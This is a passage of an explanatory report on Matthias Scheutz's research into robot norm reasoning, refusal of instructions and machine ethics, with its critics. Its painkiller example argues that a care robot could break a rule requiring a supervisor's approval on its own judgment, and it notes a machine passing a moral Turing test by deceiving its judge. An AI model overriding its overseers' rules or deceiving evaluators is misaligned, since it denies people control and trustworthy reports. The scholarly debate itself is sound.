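The lab kept working on how robots refuse instructions. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes robots that check whether a person has the authority to give an instruction and whether they themselves can and should carry it out, and that give their reasons if they refuse. But six years after the Nao demonstration, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) still described the dialogues that such robots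 could hold as "rudimentary".

### When norms conflict

The Nao had to weigh an order against one safety rule. With more norms, a robot may be unable to obey them all. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict between two duties implies that everything is obligatory. A system that learns from rewards avoids that problem, but it has no explicit norms it could cite to explain its actions.

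Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg, another member of his lab, combined the two approaches in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). They acknowledge funding from an ONR MURI grant and an NSF grant. They write each norm as a pair ⟨*w*, φ⟩. The weight *w* is a positive number for the norm's importance, and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot also has a Markov decision process, a model of its world that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

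At every time step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one costs its weight. The violation cost of a whole course of action is

Σ γ*ᵗ* · *W*ₜ

where *W*ₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost.

Their test case was a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000). It faced these conflicts, among others:

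- A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97 and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits.
- Broken glass would damage the robot and injure a person who walks in, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening at each step. Leaving the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming costs 200, so the robot vacuums and accepts the damage.
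- The glass is there again, but now the person is on the phone in the other room and the robot can warn them. There is an 80% chance that the call is still going when it arrives. Interrupting and then leaving the glass forever costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts.

The method's main attraction is that a person can read these choices and argue with them. The phone case shows how much can depend on a technical setting, the discount factor γ. Almost all of the penalty in that case is the 100 for a room that stays dirty forever, and that number comes from setting γ to 0.99. If γ were 0.996, the penalty for the same dirty room would be 250, and the robot would do better to vacuum the glass, even with the same norms and weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz called it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

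The approach also has practical limits. People have to supply the norms and their weights, and the robot needs the probability of every outcome. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step, and twenty, which is far fewer than human communities have, would give over a million.

### How much of the promise did the project keep?

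The MURI project produced a great deal of research on moral psychology, logic, language and the ethics of robot touch. Its publication list runs to 2019 and includes the 2017 work in which a robot learned what a handle was.

The promised final demonstrations are harder to find in these results. The Nao worked with one safety principle and a cooperative partner, and the vacuum cleaner existed only in simulation. Malle had hoped to test whether people would accept a real robot's decisions and explanations, but participants in the dilemma studies judged imaginary robots in written stories. The project studied human judgments and built separate mechanisms for handling norms, but these three results fall well short of a robot that combines the mechanisms and acts ethically in a changing situation.

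### Things nobody foresaw

The simulated vacuum cleaner started with a complete model of what could happen. Scheutz has also worked on open worlds, which can contain objects, agents or events that the designers did not foresee.

In 2020 Scheutz and Vasanth Sarathy, then a doctoral candidate at Tufts, won one of four grand prizes in the NSF 2026 Idea Machine. The competition, which drew more than 800 entries, sought ideas to shape the agency's research agenda. Their proposal, "From Thinking to Inventing", was about what machines can invent and how, and it won $26,000, according to Tufts Now's *Tufts Team Wins a Grand Prize in NSF Idea Machine Competition*. People who lack the right tool often find a new use for something they already have, and Scheutz wanted robots in space or in care work to improvise in the same way. The prize was for the research question alone, though NSF planned to invite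 proposals for workshops and small exploratory grants on the winning themes.

"A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds", published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a working system. Shivam Goel and Panagiotis Lymperopoulos, both doctoral students at Tufts, shared first authorship, and Scheutz was one of the faculty members on the team. Birsen explains in *AI capable of handling the unexpected* that the architecture combines symbolic planning, reinforcement learning and neural networks for vision with counterfactual reasoning, which means reasoning about what would happen in hypothetical situations.

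A planner alone fails when the world no longer matches its rules, and relearning everything by trial and error is slow. An agent that combines planning and learning can keep the knowledge that still holds and learn only what has changed. The team reported that its agents completed tasks efficiently in simulated environments despite unexpected changes. Two co-authors, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas, evaluated the system, which others had built at Tufts. However, Birsen's article gives no success rates, and the unexpected changes were programmed into the simulations.

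The work closely matches the aims of DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, a completed US military research programme on AI that can cope with novelty in open worlds. DARPA's summary does not mention Scheutz or Tufts, and Birsen names no funder, so the programme's funding of the paper is unconfirmed.

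## What does he say publicly about the risks of robots and AI?

Scheutz's warnings about robots also start from the open world. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a chapter he wrote in about 2014, he argues that robots will hurt people in situations their designers never thought of, and that the remedy is to make norms part of the software that chooses a robot's actions. He made the case again in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017). Taken together, the argument runs:

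1. Robots that make some decisions on their own already work among people, and more capable ones will follow.
2. People expect those around them to keep norms, from basic etiquette to the law, and robots in human settings will have to meet the same expectations.
3. Designers can't anticipate every use and setting, and a robot that learns on the job is even harder to predict.
4. Any everyday decision can become one in which acting, or failing to act, harms someone.
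5. The software that selects a robot's actions takes no account of norms, so the robot will sometimes cause harm that it could have avoided. It won't notice, so it can't learn from the mistake.
6. A ban on such robots is unrealistic. Their architectures should therefore represent norms explicitly and reason with them.

Scheutz uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent has precautions built into its design, while an explicit agent can identify what matters morally in a situation and work out what to do. Scheutz thinks that precautions fail outside the settings they were designed for. In one of his examples, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because its collision avoidance has detected a worker, and the worker runs into it.

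Much of the chapter explains why a few extra rules won't help. Suppose a rule requires a robot to do something that is wrong in its present situation. A programmer adds a list of forbidden actions, so the robot stands still. Standing still may also be wrong, so the programmer forbids that too and has the robot choose the best permitted action. This fails when the robot faces a situation in which every option is forbidden.

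A robot could fall back on the action with the highest utility, the score its software gives to outcomes, but that score may not reflect how serious each wrong is. Even if the software lowers the score for moral wrongs, a robot that finds a badly wounded person might still call for help and wait, because carrying the person to hospital would use too much energy.

His main example is a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down, so it must either break the rule or let the patient suffer. A human carer might feel empathy, hand over the drug and justify it to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz wants robots to be capable of something similar.

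The example shows that a fixed rule can fail, but a robot that represents both duties still has to know which takes priority. The chapter leaves that question open and sets aside how a robot would recognise a morally charged situation. The weighted norms of the simulated vacuum cleaner were a later attempt to set priorities. Scheutz concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of. Malle, Bello and Scheutz, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, likewise found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Scheutz thinks the engineering should go ahead anyway, because companies will put robots on the market before psychologists and philosophers agree.

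In 2017 he wrote that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence. That included his own, DIARC, although a robot running it had refused unsafe orders two years earlier.

### Would ordinary safety engineering be enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the Delft ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins quoted Scheutz's chapter and rejected its conclusion. They argued that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they use them. For example, lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres.

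They also distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works with frail people, but its trainers only need it to be safe and reliable. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decisions. They argued that if every machine that might do harm needed moral reasoning, phones, fridges and kettles would need it too.

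The point about kettles seems weak, because a kettle doesn't choose between actions and Scheutz was writing about machines that do. The point about roles is much better. In the painkiller example, someone decided to put a robot in charge of medication and to rely on one wireless connection. A backup phone line would have solved that morning's problem without any moral reasoning.

Scheutz's answer is that such fixes cover only the cases someone has thought of, and that precautions can themselves do harm, as they did to the warehouse worker. This answer is stronger for robots with more general jobs. A company can redesign a warehouse around its robots, but it has much less control over a home where someone may ask a robot for almost anything.

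Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worried about robots that overrule people. If an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine, it isn't obvious whether a good robot would fetch it. In 2012 Scheutz himself wrote that it was unclear whether robots should ever contradict human commands, even for the sake of a larger goal, although people in his experiments had accepted a robot's refusals when it gave reasons.

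Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) responded on behalf of machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical behaviour into AI systems. They described its goal as producing agents that are either implicitly or explicitly ethical. By that description, the field already includes much of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, and the remaining dispute is whether any robot needs to be explicitly ethical.

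### Learning values by watching people

Other critics accept that machines need values but doubt that anyone can write them down, because explicit rules seem too rigid to cover the range of real situations. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark therefore suggested inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a machine infers the rewards that would explain the behaviour it observes, rather than starting with rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It could therefore learn human values by watching people.

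In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz agreed that programmers can't hard-code all of morality, but argued that inverse reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself.

A program that learns by watching others may pick up bad behaviour. In one imagined case, a shop sells a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper. Buying it gains the shopper $30. Stealing it gains $60, minus a penalty of $100 if the shop catches the thief. Ignoring a small cost for time spent in the shop, stealing is better on average than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A program that learns from rewards will then steal, and a second program that learns by watching the first will learn to steal too.

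Observation also leaves gaps, because a learner sees only the situations that other people happen to get into and doesn't find out why they acted as they did. Norms exist partly to spare people from having to try everything, and a robot shouldn't need to stab someone to learn that stabbing is wrong.

Their most technical objection concerns norms that depend on the past. Imagine a robot waiter in a hallway between a kitchen and a dining room. If it has just come from the kitchen, it must go on to the dining room, and if it has come from the dining room, it must go on to the kitchen. Suppose that the robot's model of the world records only its present location. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function

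R : S × A × S → ℝ

which gives a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. For any such function, some fixed policy π : S → A, with one action for each state, earns the maximum reward. But a fixed policy always turns the same way in the hallway, so it breaks a norm half the time. Choosing at random does no better.

The robot could remember which room it came from, but Arnold and colleagues replied that something other than inverse reinforcement learning would have to select what to remember. To cover every conceivable norm, the robot would need to remember its whole history. It would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen. This is a limit, but a robot in a hospital or a restaurant doesn't have to obey every conceivable norm, so a little well-chosen memory might be enough.

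Their last complaint was about accountability. People judge an action by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms that apply and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. One nurse might call a doctor for a patient in pain while another holds the patient's hand. Both follow the same norm, but a learner that only compares movements could easily miss this. If the learner gets something wrong, it has no explicit norm that a person could find and correct.

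They proposed a hybrid, in which a robot learns from rewards but only among the actions that best satisfy its explicit norms. In their small example, a program must cross a three-by-three grid to reach either of two goals. It normally goes to the easier one, but if a norm forbids that square, it learns the route to the other. People could state such norms in ordinary language, or the robot could infer them from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz later tested their own method of inferring norms against inverse reinforcement learning, and argued that their method can work even when the observed agent pursues only rewards.

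The hybrid still has the shoplifting problem, because a robot that infers norms from thieves will infer bad ones. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that this difficulty affects all moral learning by observation, but they claim the hybrid has an advantage because a person can correct an explicit norm by talking to the robot. Their criticism is strongest against systems that learn from behaviour alone, and applies less well to today's language models, which also learn from written principles and can be corrected in words.

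### Why a good conversation proves little

A robot that is supposed to have moral competence needs to be tested for it. One proposed test adapts Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell its answers from a person's.

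In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) rejected the test as a standard because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by giving acceptable answers based on poor reasoning. A care robot could discuss pain relief sensitively and still leave its patient without a painkiller. Human answers are also a questionable target, since a machine might be able to behave better than the person it imitates.

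They proposed verification instead, saying that designers should make the system's decision process transparent and base it on explicitly represented norms, so that others can examine its reasoning and predict its behaviour. Scheutz also holds a patent on a system that would test a robot's behaviour against norms in simulation and could override the robot or shut it down if it failed the test.

Verification seems the better standard for a machine that can do physical harm, but it is much easier to apply to DIARC's scripts than to a large neural network. It also checks a robot only against the norms it was given, so a robot with bad norms could pass. In the 2014 chapter, Scheutz still listed whether people would accept a morally competent robot as an open question, and answering it requires studying people as well as inspecting software.

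### Should robots have feelings?

The carer who breaks the rule about painkillers does so partly out of empathy. Scheutz thinks that human moral reasoning probably depends on such emotions, which raises the question of whether robots should have them. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, from 2012, he argued that every available design can cause harm:

- A robot without affect may help a patient out of bed perfectly well, but if she winces and it doesn't react, she may conclude that it doesn't care.
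- A robot that only displays affect will upset people if it does so badly. If it does so well, they may become attached to a machine that feels nothing for them.
- A robot with genuine affect could itself suffer.

The attachment in the second case is what he calls a unidirectional emotional bond. He had warned about such bonds while still at Indiana, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. His example was a hacker who takes over a personal robot and uses its owner's affection to sell her things. Guilt or empathy might stop a human friend from doing this, but the robot would feel neither. He even suggested that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies" by exploiting emotions that evolved for relationships between people. The danger to individual owners is much easier to believe than this larger claim, which nothing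 in the one-page abstract supports.

He thought designers couldn't easily avoid the problem by making robots less lifelike, because people form such impressions even of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. He concluded that genuine affect was the lesser evil and gave five reasons for pursuing it. Working models of affect would help psychologists test their theories. Affect can also produce good enough decisions when there is no time to calculate the best one, and social emotions such as empathy might steer a robot towards ethical choices. Sufficiently complex machines may develop emotions whether or not anyone intends it, much as an overloaded computer can get stuck shuffling data in and out of memory. Finally, a robot with feelings could return its owner's affection. He acknowledged that this would trade the possible suffering of machines against that of people.

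That last reason is doubtful. A robot that can love its owner may not love them, and a company could exploit the owner's attachment even if the robot returned it. Selling millions of machines that could suffer might also be very bad.

The dilemma depends on what counts as genuine affect. The simulated agents of 2001 had affective states in Scheutz's functional sense, but there is little reason to worry that they suffered because they had a hunger signal. The dilemma concerns machines with human-like minds that are aware of their own states, which in 2012 he considered far beyond anyone's ability to build. Without such machines, designers can only choose between robots that display affect and robots that don't.

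A later paper, *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), which Scheutz wrote with Law, Chita-Tegmark and others, addresses that more immediate problem. It considers the benefits of attachment alongside the risks of one-sided bonds, deception and subconscious influence, and recommends rethinking people's relationships with social robots to keep the benefits and reduce the harm.

### Deployment, business and defence money

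Scheutz has never expected moral arguments to stop the development of these machines. In the 2012 paper he wrote that governments might ban particular products but could not stop basic research, because ambitious funding programmes in Japan, South Korea, the European Union and the United States had given the field too much momentum. He held researchers in AI and robotics responsible for the ethics, which they could not leave to philosophers.

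In February 2020, after he and Sarathy won the NSF prize for their proposal on inventive machines, The Tufts Daily asked him about the risks of more independent machines. He said they need "built-in ethical guidelines" from the beginning, so that they don't set their own goals or adopt goals that conflict with the ones people give them. In the same interview he said there was nothing intelligent in the AI of the time, only customised programs that relied on statistics and did not reason. General-purpose models have since made that description outdated, but his point about goals matters more as machines become more capable.

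By March 2025 his concern had shifted to the companies releasing AI. He told Tufts Now that academics must "push back against the premature technology deployment" by large tech corporations and offer solutions that are "workable, safe and ethical". He did not name a company or product, or say what would make a deployment premature. The remark is compatible with his earlier view that a ban is unrealistic, since he objected to the timing of releases rather than the technology.

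Scheutz is in business through Thinking Robots and has received defence funding. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged the Navy's MURI grant in their 2017 paper, which doesn't discuss military uses. The 2014 chapter does mention combat robots, and one of its examples is a military transport vehicle carrying wounded people that decides not to go back behind enemy lines for missing soldiers. Scheutz uses the case to show why robots need moral competence, but doesn't discuss whether armies should have such machines.

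Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought the amount of funding for machine ethics made it more urgent to scrutinize the field's arguments more closely. They also pointed out that calling a robot "moral" could make it more desirable and therefore more profitable. They did not direct either remark at Scheutz or his company.
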